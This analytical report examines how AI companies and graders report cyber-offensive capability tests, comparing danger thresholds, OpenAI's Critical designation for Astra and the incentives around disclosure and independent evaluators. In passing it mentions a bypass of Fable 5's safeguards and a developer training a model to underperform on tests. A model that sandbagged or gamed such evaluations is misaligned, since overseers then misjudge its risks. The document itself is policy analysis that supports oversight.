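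Outside testing before release was more common, but it is a poor substitute for that kind of review. AISI, CAISI and the testing company Irregular examined GPT-5.5's cyber skills. In its answers to the index's survey, OpenAI said outside testers generally needed its approval to publish what they found before release, and that it had the final say over what appeared in the system card. Favourable outside results in a system card are therefore weaker evidence than the same results in a tester's own report. OpenAI also said these tests finished only after the model had been used broadly inside the company. It did say that the two government bodies and METR had no financial ties to it.

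Readers can learn very little about exploit development in particular from a C+. The index's summaries of dangerous-capability tests cover five areas, including cyber, and those tests are one of six indicators. With equal weights, the cyber tests would directly account for about a thirtieth of the grade, although cyber details also affect indicators such as elicitation. A company could therefore have excellent evidence about exploits and a mediocre grade, or the reverse. The panelists' published biographies mention no experience of finding or exploiting software flaws, so a panel of security researchers might have noticed different problems.

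### A checklist for reports

Graders using STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, answer specific questions about a report instead of judging it by overall impression. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. A report earns one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for meeting only its stated minimum and nothing otherwise. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

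Under the graders' criteria, a developer should state which threat a test concerns and what score would show that the model has or lacks the dangerous capability. It should give an example question and describe how the answers were marked. It should also specify the exact model version, the active safeguards, the elicitation methods, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and a human baseline or other comparison. Finally, it should explain how the results led to its overall judgement and what evidence would have changed that judgement.

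McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the second of these requirements with an invented laboratory test on which novices score 60%. Before running the test, the developer registers that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill. A score of 60% or more would be only some evidence of danger and would require further tests. OpenAI's 70% for Deep Research came with no such statement.

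*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were at least partly met somewhere in the three reports, but individual tests met far fewer. The best-documented test in the Opus 4 report at least partly met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. No report gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or concrete conditions under which the developer would have reached a different conclusion. Stein-Perlman had complained about the last two gaps, which the checklist identified systematically.

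Reed and colleagues also show how omitting a detail can mislead readers. On a virology test, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer from a list. The test's makers later ran a harder version in which a model had to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The harder version suggests substantial progress that the first did not show. OpenAI had disclosed the format but not how it might affect the scores, and the test's makers had not yet published their recommended method.

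No cyber version of STREAM appears to exist, although McCaslin and colleagues thought that extending the standard to cybersecurity would be relatively straightforward. The nearest alternatives serve other purposes. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, covers how companies should apply their safety frameworks to cyber risk. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) calls for tests whose design, scoring and difficulty are clear and ideally open to inspection, but it states this as a principle and doesn't provide a checklist. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) offers a reporting framework, based on a review of 52 papers, that covers baselines, contamination and replication for AI tests of any kind.

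A cyber version would need some questions that matter less in biology. Developers would have to state the token budget, whether the model saw the source code or a patch, which of the target's protections were on, and whether the flaws were public before the model's training ended. These details change results greatly, as ExploitGym's tests with protections on and off showed. Printing an example task with an unpatched flaw would be dangerous, but a developer could print one with a patched flaw.

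STREAM also partly addresses the information hazard. A developer may leave out a sensitive detail without losing marks if it gives the detail to an independent body, such as AISI, and that body vouches for it in the report. The same arrangement would suit elicitation methods that a company wants to keep from attackers or competitors.

### Limits of grading

The graders work mainly from documents that the companies wrote. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Its introduction, for example, repeats Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-days, at costs "as low as under $50 per run", without mentioning the doubts about that evidence. The per-run price is also misleading by itself, because the OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs.

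Its summaries can also be wrong or inconsistent. One passage describes Anthropic's Cybench scoring as pass@10, which requires only one success in ten attempts, and another describes it as the average success rate over ten trials. The panel saw both descriptions, and a grader would need Anthropic's own report to tell which was right.

The lack of fixed weights makes the grades harder to interpret. Suppose a company earns an A, worth 4 points, on four of the six indicators and an F, worth 0, on uplift trials and independent review. A panelist who gives those two indicators a tenth of the total weight would arrive at 3.6, a B+, while one who gives them half would arrive at 2.0, a C. Both would be following the rules, and readers could not tell which weighting had prevailed because individual grades are confidential. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) avoids this problem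 by publishing a percentage weight for every item, including one for elicitation. Readers can see these weights and recalculate the score with their own, though fixed weights are not necessarily better judgements.

Graders may also reward disclosure rather than sound evidence. The index's elicitation indicator measures how transparently companies describe their strategy. STREAM judges only the quality of reporting, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using it directly to decide whether a model is safe. A company that runs each cyber task once with default settings and describes this in full would earn a better mark for reporting elicitation than one that runs each task 50 times with specialised tools but publishes a single sentence about it. Yet the first company's low scores would be much weaker evidence of safety.

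Developers still deserve some credit for disclosure, because it lets others find weaknesses in their evidence. Stein-Perlman could compare Anthropic's 0.24 with METR's 0.51 only because Anthropic had published its score. Meta said it had tested Llama 4 for cyber capabilities but released no results, so he could criticise only the lack of disclosure. A list of faults in published reports therefore tends to make the most open companies look worst. The index avoids this by giving low grades to companies that publish almost nothing, but DeepSeek's F does not show that it ran no tests.

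Agreement among the graders is weaker confirmation than it seems, since they read the same documents and sometimes each other's work. The Future of Life Institute cites Stein-Perlman's websites as an inspiration. Of the three people who applied STREAM, two had led its development and the third was a co-author. As a precaution, two analysts assessed most tests separately, all three then discussed every judgement, and they sent the results to the companies for comment. They still expected reasonable people to disagree with some of the marks.

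Grades also go out of date quickly. The index graded Opus 4.7 but not the more capable Mythos Preview, and its evidence cutoff was six days before Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The models behind the main disputes of 2026 therefore had no risk-assessment grade of their own.

From 2028, an Illinois law, SB 315, will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year and to show the auditor unredacted versions of what they publish under the law. The developer can pay for the audit but cannot make payment depend on the result. An auditor with that access could catch a false statement that no reader of a system card could detect. But the audit covers whether a company has followed its own safety framework and met the law's related duties. If the framework sets no danger level for exploit development, a company could pass the audit without explaining why its cyber results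 were safe.

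## The words and thresholds different bodies use

An auditor can tell whether a company has followed its safety framework only if the framework clearly defines what counts as dangerous. Most definitions of dangerous cyber capability rely on words such as "material", "significant" and "severe". Government bodies use different terms, so anyone comparing a company's claim with an official warning must first work out whether the two are about the same thing.

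### Six ways to state a finding

The table below compares four developers with two British government bodies. OpenAI's terms come from its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), whose thresholds it was still applying in September 2026. The other developers' wording comes from the Frontier Model Forum, which collected its members' thresholds as of January 2026. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so its row shows the older version.

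| Body | Term | Actor assumed | Baseline | Evidence | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High" or "Critical" capability | None named; Critical describes a model working without human intervention | "Existing bottlenecks" for High, none for Critical | Automated tests, expert assessments and overall judgement | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
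| Anthropic (January 2026) | Ability to "significantly enhance or automate" destructive attacks | None named | None in the threshold | None specified in the threshold | Possibly stronger safeguards, but not automatically |
| Google DeepMind | "Sufficient uplift" to cause additional harm "at severe scale" | None named | None in the threshold | Test scores, with an alert threshold below the danger level | Further assessment or safeguards |
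| Amazon | "Material uplift" | Someone with an undergraduate's understanding of cyberattacks | Other publicly available research or tools | None specified in the threshold | Further assessment or safeguards |
| AISI | A test result, such as a completed cyber range or a time horizon | The model acting alone | Earlier models, or a human expert's working time | Repeated runs under stated conditions | Nothing automatic, but the results inform official advice |
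| NCSC | A probability word, such as "highly likely" | Types of attacker, from capable states to less skilled groups | Existing attack methods | Classified intelligence and industry, academic and open sources | Advice to organisations and policymakers |

Of the four developers, only Amazon specifies both an actor and a baseline in its threshold. But the baseline, "other publicly available research or tools", presumably includes other companies' models, so a model could be above Amazon's threshold in January and below it in June just because a competitor had released something similar.

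OpenAI avoided this problem in biology, where it measures the help a model gives a novice against the tools available in 2021. Its cyber thresholds have no baseline date, so the "existing bottlenecks" could be those of 2021 or those that remain now that attackers have GPT-5.5. The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, remain more protective than the competitor, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

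The NCSC states its confidence more precisely than the developers do, because each of its probability words stands for a range of likelihoods. In May 2025 it judged that AI would "highly likely increase the volume and impact of cyber intrusions" by 2027. That judgement gives the likelihood of an increase but not its size, so it fits a rise of 5% as well as a rise of 500%. AISI, by contrast, gives exact figures for what a model did in a test but no probability that similar attacks will succeed elsewhere.

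### OpenAI's three statements of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI made three easily confused statements about its models' cyber capabilities, and only the last reported a finding. It treated one model as High in February, said in August that it could not rule out that another was Critical, and announced in September that this second model was Critical.

The February wording followed from a policy OpenAI had announced two months earlier. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach" the High level. Its models' score on a capture-the-flag exercise had risen from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. The first model it treated as High was GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and it did so as a precaution. "Treated as High" refers to the safeguards OpenAI applied, not to a finding that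 the model could do what the High threshold describes.

Such a precaution makes sense whenever

probability of danger × cost of missing it > cost of unnecessary safeguards

If missing a real danger would be 20 times as bad as applying safeguards unnecessarily, a company should treat a model as High whenever the probability that it is dangerous is above 5%. Readers who know only that OpenAI treated a model as High therefore cannot tell whether it thought that probability was 6% or 90%.

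On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which it had not yet released. How much this statement means depends on the testing behind it, because a company that had run no tests could truthfully say the same about any model. As evidence, OpenAI cited strong preliminary results and expert assessments, and said that it had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High rather than Critical. But it gave no scores, so outsiders could not judge how close Astra was to Critical.

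Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary and said only that Astra "may" meet the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) kept the "may". The headline of eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) left it out, two weeks before OpenAI concluded that the threshold had been met.

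On September 1, OpenAI wrote that it now believed Astra "meets" the Critical threshold, making it the first model the company has given that designation. Outsiders can test this claim against the definition. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many important, well-protected systems and write working exploits for them with no human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of end-to-end attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

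OpenAI did not specify in its announcement which condition Astra met, but most of the evidence there concerns zero-day exploits. In expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and built an exploit chain that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary account full control. These results are much stronger evidence than Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, because the flaws were new. But one browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" systems, and OpenAI did not explain how much the experts helped.

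AISI's later test on a hardened network is relevant to the other condition because the Astra models received an objective and devised their own techniques for reaching it. The objective was narrow and the network was simulated, but the test and OpenAI's own results together make the designation look justified. OpenAI's announcement alone did not show that Astra fully met either condition.

The wording also had practical consequences. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. This rule did not clearly apply in August, because OpenAI had not yet made a finding, although the framework also calls for additional safeguards on models the company forecasts will become Critical. OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not meet its new controls and continued some of the rest. It announced the finding and the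 sufficiency of its safeguards together, so it never declared a complete halt.

OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On August 18 it was still planning the revision, and its September announcement used the 2025 definition.

### SaferAI's scores

Vague thresholds matter more now that safety frameworks have legal force. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. It is hard to prove that a company ignored a threshold if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit Californian and European requirements, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the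 basis for managing the most serious risks.

SaferAI, the non-profit behind that assessment, scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. It published all 780 scores with quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement. The criteria come from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and who makes the decisions. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the highest score on every criterion would get 54%.

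SaferAI wants companies to begin with a *risk tolerance*, the largest risk they will accept, stated as a probability and a severity. For example, a company might accept at most a 1% chance per year that its model contributes to a cyberattack costing $1 billion. It would then choose a test result that indicates a model could exceed this limit, such as breaking into 20 of 50 hardened systems, and specify how well its safeguards must work once a model reaches that result. SaferAI argues that companies should decide in advance what safeguards a given level of danger requires, and commit to pausing if they cannot meet that standard.

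All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance. SaferAI criticises them for using words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Amazon's "material uplift" has the same weakness. Suppose 10% of moderately skilled people could find and exploit a valuable new vulnerability with public tools, and 15% could do so with Amazon's model. Amazon's threshold identifies the people and the comparison but gives no way to decide whether an increase of five percentage points is material.

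OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm, but does not specify what probability is low enough.

A high score from SaferAI would not necessarily show that a company is safe. SaferAI checks whether a framework contains a commitment without judging the commitment's quality, so a company could gain marks by choosing an arbitrary number. Older industries can estimate probabilities from decades of accident records, but a 1% limit on AI-enabled cyberattacks would rest largely on guesswork. SaferAI itself says that low scores may be natural in such a new field. The 54% figure may also be somewhat too high, because it uses the highest of twelve partly subjective marks on each criterion, and those marks will tend to be too generous. These problems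 do not justify using "material uplift" as a threshold, because outsiders cannot check it at all.

### More attackers or more attacks

Even a number can be ambiguous if it is unclear what it counts. Rodriguez and colleagues' distinction between capability uplift (more people can attack) and throughput uplift (the same people can attack more) is useful here. A simple formula relates them:

attacks per year = capable attackers × attacks per attacker

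Suppose 1,000 people can carry out a certain attack, and each does so ten times a year. A model that doubled either the number of capable people or each person's pace would raise the yearly total from 10,000 attacks to 20,000. A model that doubled both would raise it to 40,000.

Officials could reasonably call any of these increases significant, but the increases require different responses. Blocking requests could stop many of the people who could not attack without the model. Skilled groups that use the model to work faster can return to their old methods if they lose access, so defenders may have to rely more on quicker patching and detection against them.

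Amazon's threshold is mostly about capability uplift, since it depends on what a moderately skilled person could newly do. OpenAI's High threshold is more about throughput, because the framework describes the associated risk as "scaling the volume of existing cyberattacks". Anthropic's "enhance or automate" could cover both, and Google DeepMind's threshold is defined only by the resulting harm, which could come from either.

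*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, calls the High threshold vague and objects that it requires automation. A model might greatly help human attackers well before it could replace them, and the threshold might not cover that help. The threshold's wording is slightly broader than the objection implies, because it covers models that remove bottlenecks "including by" automation. But both of the threshold's examples involve automation, so OpenAI could still read it narrowly.

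Official British assessments also combine the two kinds of uplift. NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, from January 2024, uses "capability uplift" for reconnaissance and social engineering (tricking people into helping an attacker). The NCSC expected AI to make both more effective and more efficient. Greater efficiency would count as throughput uplift in Rodriguez and colleagues' terms, so the NCSC's "capability uplift" is broader than theirs.

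The word "step" is just as flexible. When AISI published its hardened-network results in December 2026, the NCSC responded with a blog post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* called the results "another step up". The results contain two different steps. The first was in capability, as GPT-5.6 Sol never took over the network and GPT-6 Astra did so in every completed run. The second was in cost and time. GPT-6.2 Astra had the same success rate as GPT-6 Astra, but Help Net Security reports that the median cost fell from $429 to $168 and the median time from 42.6 hours to 15.4.

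The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra resembles capability uplift, and the fall in cost resembles throughput uplift. Strictly, AISI measured neither, because no people took part. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, and do not show that a model could evade a capable security team.

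### The case for words

Developers have good reasons not to tie a threshold to one fixed score. The Frontier Model Forum notes that people keep patching old vulnerabilities and finding new ones, and that a capability that is advanced today may become ordinary defensive practice. It also argues that a single test is unlikely to show whether a model has crossed a threshold, and recommends combining several kinds of evidence.

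Recent scores support this. If OpenAI had set its High threshold in August 2025 at 70% on the capture-the-flag exercise where GPT-5 scored 27%, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have crossed it by November, but success on self-contained exercises would not have shown that the model could attack a defended company. A threshold based on ExploitBench would have had a different problem, because Astra may have memorized some of the flaws.

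Fixed scores also encourage gaming. A developer whose limit was 50% might stop improving its testing tools once the model reached 48%, or train the model to do badly on that kind of exercise while leaving closely related skills intact. A definition in words is harder to game this way because the developer has to consider everything it knows about the model.

These are good arguments for using several tests and revising the scores, but they do not justify keeping the scores private. OpenAI already decides beforehand which results on its automated tests would suggest that a model has reached a danger level, and it calls these results "indicative thresholds". Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, weighs the test results with other evidence and advises senior management. The framework does not list the indicative thresholds for cyber. Publishing them would not make the tests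 much easier to game, because OpenAI already knows its own thresholds. Publication would let outsiders see when the company departed from them and ask why.

### The attempt at common thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum looked for common ground in its members' frameworks and found two recurring thresholds. One concerns models that significantly help people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. The other concerns models that can carry out a whole attack without human intervention. The report also lists five tasks that could indicate whether a model has reached either threshold:

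- planning an attack
- discovering a new zero-day exploit
- developing complex malware
- gaining higher privileges inside a system
- attacking a hardened target autonomously

For each, developers should ask whether the model does significantly better than other available resources.

These bodies agree less closely than this list suggests. A model could let an experienced criminal group attack ten times as many companies, with a person approving each step, but be no use to anyone less skilled. Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 describes something similar, though it does not show how novices would have done. Such a model would fall below Amazon's threshold because a moderately skilled person would gain nothing, but it might well be High under OpenAI's framework because it removes a bottleneck to scaling.

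The Frontier Model Forum's report first defines one common threshold as helping non-experts and another as working without human intervention. The model meets neither. But the report later widens the second threshold to systems that can "automate, or scale up, portions" of an attack, which would include the model.

The report acknowledges several of these gaps. It says developers still have to judge for themselves what "significant" means, and that there is little agreement on what counts as state-of-the-art security in a target. It notes that most frameworks focus on low-skilled attackers and generally do not address highly skilled ones, who may be able to do the most harm. It also leaves open how to compare a small benefit to many novices with a large benefit to one attacker. A model that gives each of 10,000 novices an extra 0.1% chance of a successful attack adds ten expected attacks,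 the same number as a model that enables one expert group to carry out ten more. A test of individual novices would probably miss both effects.

### What a comparable statement would contain

A statement that outsiders could compare with others would specify the model version, its safeguards, the attacker, the target and its defences. It would give the budget, the baseline with a date, and the result. It would also state how confident the developer is, where its danger level lies, and what it will do as a consequence. All of this can fit in a short paragraph, as in this invented example about a model acting alone:

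> With its safeguards off and $500 of computing per attempt, our model exploited 12 of 40 browser flaws that became public after its training. It had one attempt at each flaw, with all standard browser protections on. The best model on sale in January exploited 3 under the same conditions. Our High level begins at a success rate of 25%. We are about 75% confident that the model's success rate on similar flaws is above that rate, and we have limited exploit development to vetted users. We have not tested how much the model helps novices.

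The 75% comes from sampling error. Twelve successes in 40 is a rate of 30%, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the result is only about 0.7 standard errors above the limit. A developer could separately state any other reasons it has to be more or less confident.

OpenAI's September announcement contains some of these elements. It quotes the threshold, compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol and describes the new restrictions. It leaves out how many hardened systems the experts tried, how many Astra failed to exploit, and how GPT-5.6 Sol did on the same browser and operating system. Publishing those totals would not reveal any individual flaw. AISI's description of its hardened network gives more detail on test conditions, but it also lacks a measured effect on a human attacker.

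Developers' statements could be comparable even if their danger thresholds differed. If one company set its threshold at 25% of flaws exploited and another at 50%, they would reach opposite conclusions about a model that exploited 12 of the 40 flaws. Readers could then see that the disagreement was about how much risk to accept, since both companies agreed on what the model had done.

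## Incentives to overstate or understate capability

A developer that words its results precisely still chooses which tests to run and which results to publish. Critics often accuse AI companies of exaggerating what their models can do to win customers, investors and influence over the law. But companies also have reasons to understate a model's abilities, because a high result can delay a release or lead the government to intervene.

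### The case that alarm pays

Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* that readers should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until someone independent verifies them. He quoted a commentator who likens Anthropic's launches to Apple's yearly iPhone launches, except that Anthropic's product is "existential dread". Anthropic did not put Mythos Preview on general sale, but the announcement may still have drawn customers to its other models. It may also have impressed potential investors. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares on the stock market, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

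David Sacks made a political version of the accusation in October 2025, when he was the White House's AI adviser. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes his claim that Anthropic was pursuing "regulatory capture", which means shaping rules to suit oneself, often at the expense of smaller rivals. Anthropic had opposed a plan to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, adds that it was the only major AI lab to back SB 53, a Californian transparency law. But SB 53 applies to leading AI labs, including Anthropic, so it is a poor example of a law that protects Anthropic from start-ups. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The investor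 Reid Hoffman, whose firm had invested in Anthropic, also defended the company.

Sacks took the warning about Mythos Preview more seriously. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he still thought people should ask whether Anthropic's warnings were a tactic, but considered the cyber claim "more on the real side". This concession counts for more than Hoffman's praise because Sacks had reason to dismiss the claim. However, he based it on the reasoning that models that get better at coding will also get better at finding bugs and combining them into exploits, not on a test.

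One reply to the charge of hype is that a company that withholds a model gives up the revenue from selling it, although outsiders could not tell in April whether Mythos Preview was ready for general sale. Another is that false alarms damage a company's reputation. Tangermann, in *Top Security Experts Alarmed by Power of Anthropic's New Hacker AI*, quotes Sacks's warning that Anthropic would have "a serious credibility problem" if the threats did not materialise. But Anthropic might avoid that damage by crediting the absence of attacks to its own precautions. A third reply points to Clark's remark that Mythos was not a "special model" and that other companies would have similar systems within months. That would be an odd way to sell the model, but it does support a case for regulation.

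Alarm can also backfire. Sacks later used Anthropic's own lobbying to defend the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Newport sensibly advised waiting for verification, but he did not apply that advice to Anthropic's critics. He cited the chief executive of Hugging Face and a researcher at AISLE as separate evidence that small models could find the showcased flaws. A reader pointed out in the comments that both were describing AISLE's test, which gave the models the vulnerable function directly, often with hints. Newport also dismissed Mythos Preview's improvement over Opus 4.6 on a cybersecurity benchmark as incremental, although the rise from 66.6% to 83.1% means that it failed about half as many tasks.

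Anthropic has overstated the request rate in its GTG-1002 report, which it later corrected, and how often reviewers agreed with Mythos Preview's severity ratings. Both errors made its claims more impressive, as the incentive argument predicts. But careless editing and an unrepresentative sample could also explain them, and nobody appears to have published direct evidence of motive, such as an internal message.

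### The case that reassurance pays

Finding that a model is dangerous can cost its developer money. Such a finding can halt development under OpenAI's framework, and the June order cost Anthropic more than two weeks of revenue from Fable 5.

A company can avoid these consequences without publishing a false number, either by testing weakly, as Anthropic may have done on research engineering tasks, or by interpreting a borderline result in its own favor. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more favorable to the August report. METR agreed that the risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed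 Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a stronger reading from Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research.

A company can also loosen its commitments. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the fourth level of its safety framework, including the tests that would give early warning of it, by the time a model reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without publishing those tests. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 policy, and that the current policy did contain thresholds for the fourth level. The revision came seven months before the release, so the timing is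 only weak evidence that Anthropic changed the rule to release this model.

None of these cases is about exploits, and the motive is again only an inference. In cybersecurity, OpenAI acted against this incentive when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability before showing that the model met the definition.

Both incentives can affect a company at once. In June Anthropic said that Mythos 5 was better than any other model at exploiting vulnerabilities, and also that Amazon's method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards had exposed none of Mythos 5's unique abilities. Both claims could be true, although the first helps to sell the model and the second helps to keep it on the market. A critic who attributes every warning to marketing and every reassurance to fear of regulation can explain anything the company says, true or false, so the explanation doesn't help readers decide which claims to believe.

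### What a motive can establish

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is a large advance in exploit development. The developer would announce a large advance 90% of the time if there were one and, because of its incentives, 60% of the time if there were not. After the announcement, the reader's estimate should rise to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60%

An independent tester then checks the claim with a method that succeeds 90% of the time when such a claim is true and 10% of the time when it is false. If the check succeeds, the estimate should rise to

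(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 93%

If it fails, the estimate should fall to about 14%.

Newport's advice amounts to assuming that the developer would make the announcement just as often if it were false. The reader would then stay at 50% after the announcement, and a successful check would raise the estimate to 90%. That is close to 93%, so people who disagree about how far to trust a company should nearly agree once a good independent check exists.

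The announcement also never lowers the estimate below 50%, provided the developer is at least as likely to make the claim when it is true as when it is false. A motive to exaggerate can therefore make a claim worthless as evidence, but cannot make it evidence that the model is weak. Someone who thinks Mythos Preview was no great advance needs an argument about the tests, such as the lack of a sandbox in Anthropic's Firefox experiment.

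The 60% figure for false claims is invented. Nobody has measured the real figure for any developer, though a company's record gives some indication of it. For Anthropic, the serious flaws that have since appeared on its dashboard are a reason to lower the figure, and the corrected request rate is a reason to raise it.

### Everyone else's interests

The US government was in a dispute with Anthropic when it issued the June order. Boak and O'Brien report that in February President Trump tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude after a disagreement over a Pentagon contract. The defence secretary also tried to declare the company a supply-chain risk. These disputes may have made officials more willing to believe the worst about Fable 5, although Sacks denied any connection. The administration also has a reason to play down AI's dangers, since Sacks argues that too much regulation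 could make the US lose its race with China.

AISI has an incentive to overstate the dangers of AI, because they make its work look more useful. It also relies on developers' cooperation to test models before release, which gives it a reason to soften findings they might dislike. But AISI published the weaknesses of its simulated networks alongside its results, which it probably wouldn't have done if it were trying to exaggerate.

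Glasswing partners received free credits and early access, so they had reasons to praise Mythos Preview. Amazon reported a weakness in Fable 5 despite being one of Anthropic's largest investors. This seems to make its report more credible, though Amazon also develops competing models.

Some sceptics also have a commercial interest. AISLE has its own system for finding vulnerabilities and gains if customers believe they do not need Mythos Preview. Hugging Face, whose chief executive promoted AISLE's result, distributes open models. These interests justify a careful look at AISLE's test, but its main weakness would be just as serious whoever had run it.

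Evaluators depend on developers even when they take no money. METR's *Featured Research* page says METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens. METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit its summary of tests on Claude Opus 5.5 before METR signed off on the final text. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team.

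This dependence had a documented effect on the report that METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, wrote after investigating the Hugging Face break-in. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the two groups said they did not want to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and this concern shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They stood by their findings. The evaluators disclosed this motive themselves, whereas in most cases it has to be inferred.

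### Arrangements that help

An evaluator who registers a test in advance publishes the method, and what would count as success, before seeing any results. Otherwise a developer can commission several tests and publish only the one it likes. Suppose the developer in the earlier example arranged four independent checks and announced only a success. If its claim were false, the chance that at least one check would succeed is

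1 − 0.9^4 ≈ 34%

instead of 10%. A reader who started at 60% should then go up only to about 81%, not 93%. Registration would show the reader that three other checks existed. A right to publish would let the evaluators report the failures themselves.

The developer should not be the only one deciding what evaluators see. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but Reuters reports that they spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data, so a report written after the first two days would have relied on incomplete records.

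Developers usually keep the right to remove confidential material from evaluators' reports, so it matters whether evaluators may describe what was removed. METR's recent agreements allow this. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a review of four companies, states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions except where the text notes it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers know that they are largely taking METR's word for the conclusions.

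Disclosing funding lets readers look for conflicts of interest but does not remove them. Anthropic's first named evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and that the two already run a joint business group. An open letter from evaluators, signed by more than 200 researchers, argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should be financially independent of the company. Accenture may be large enough to meet this condition, but its joint business group with Anthropic means it does not meet the letter's.

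### What the embedded evaluators have delivered

In September 2026 Amodei promised to bring in *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. He said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access". But Reuters' sources say both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as October 5. Anthropic called this an inaccurate description of some of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

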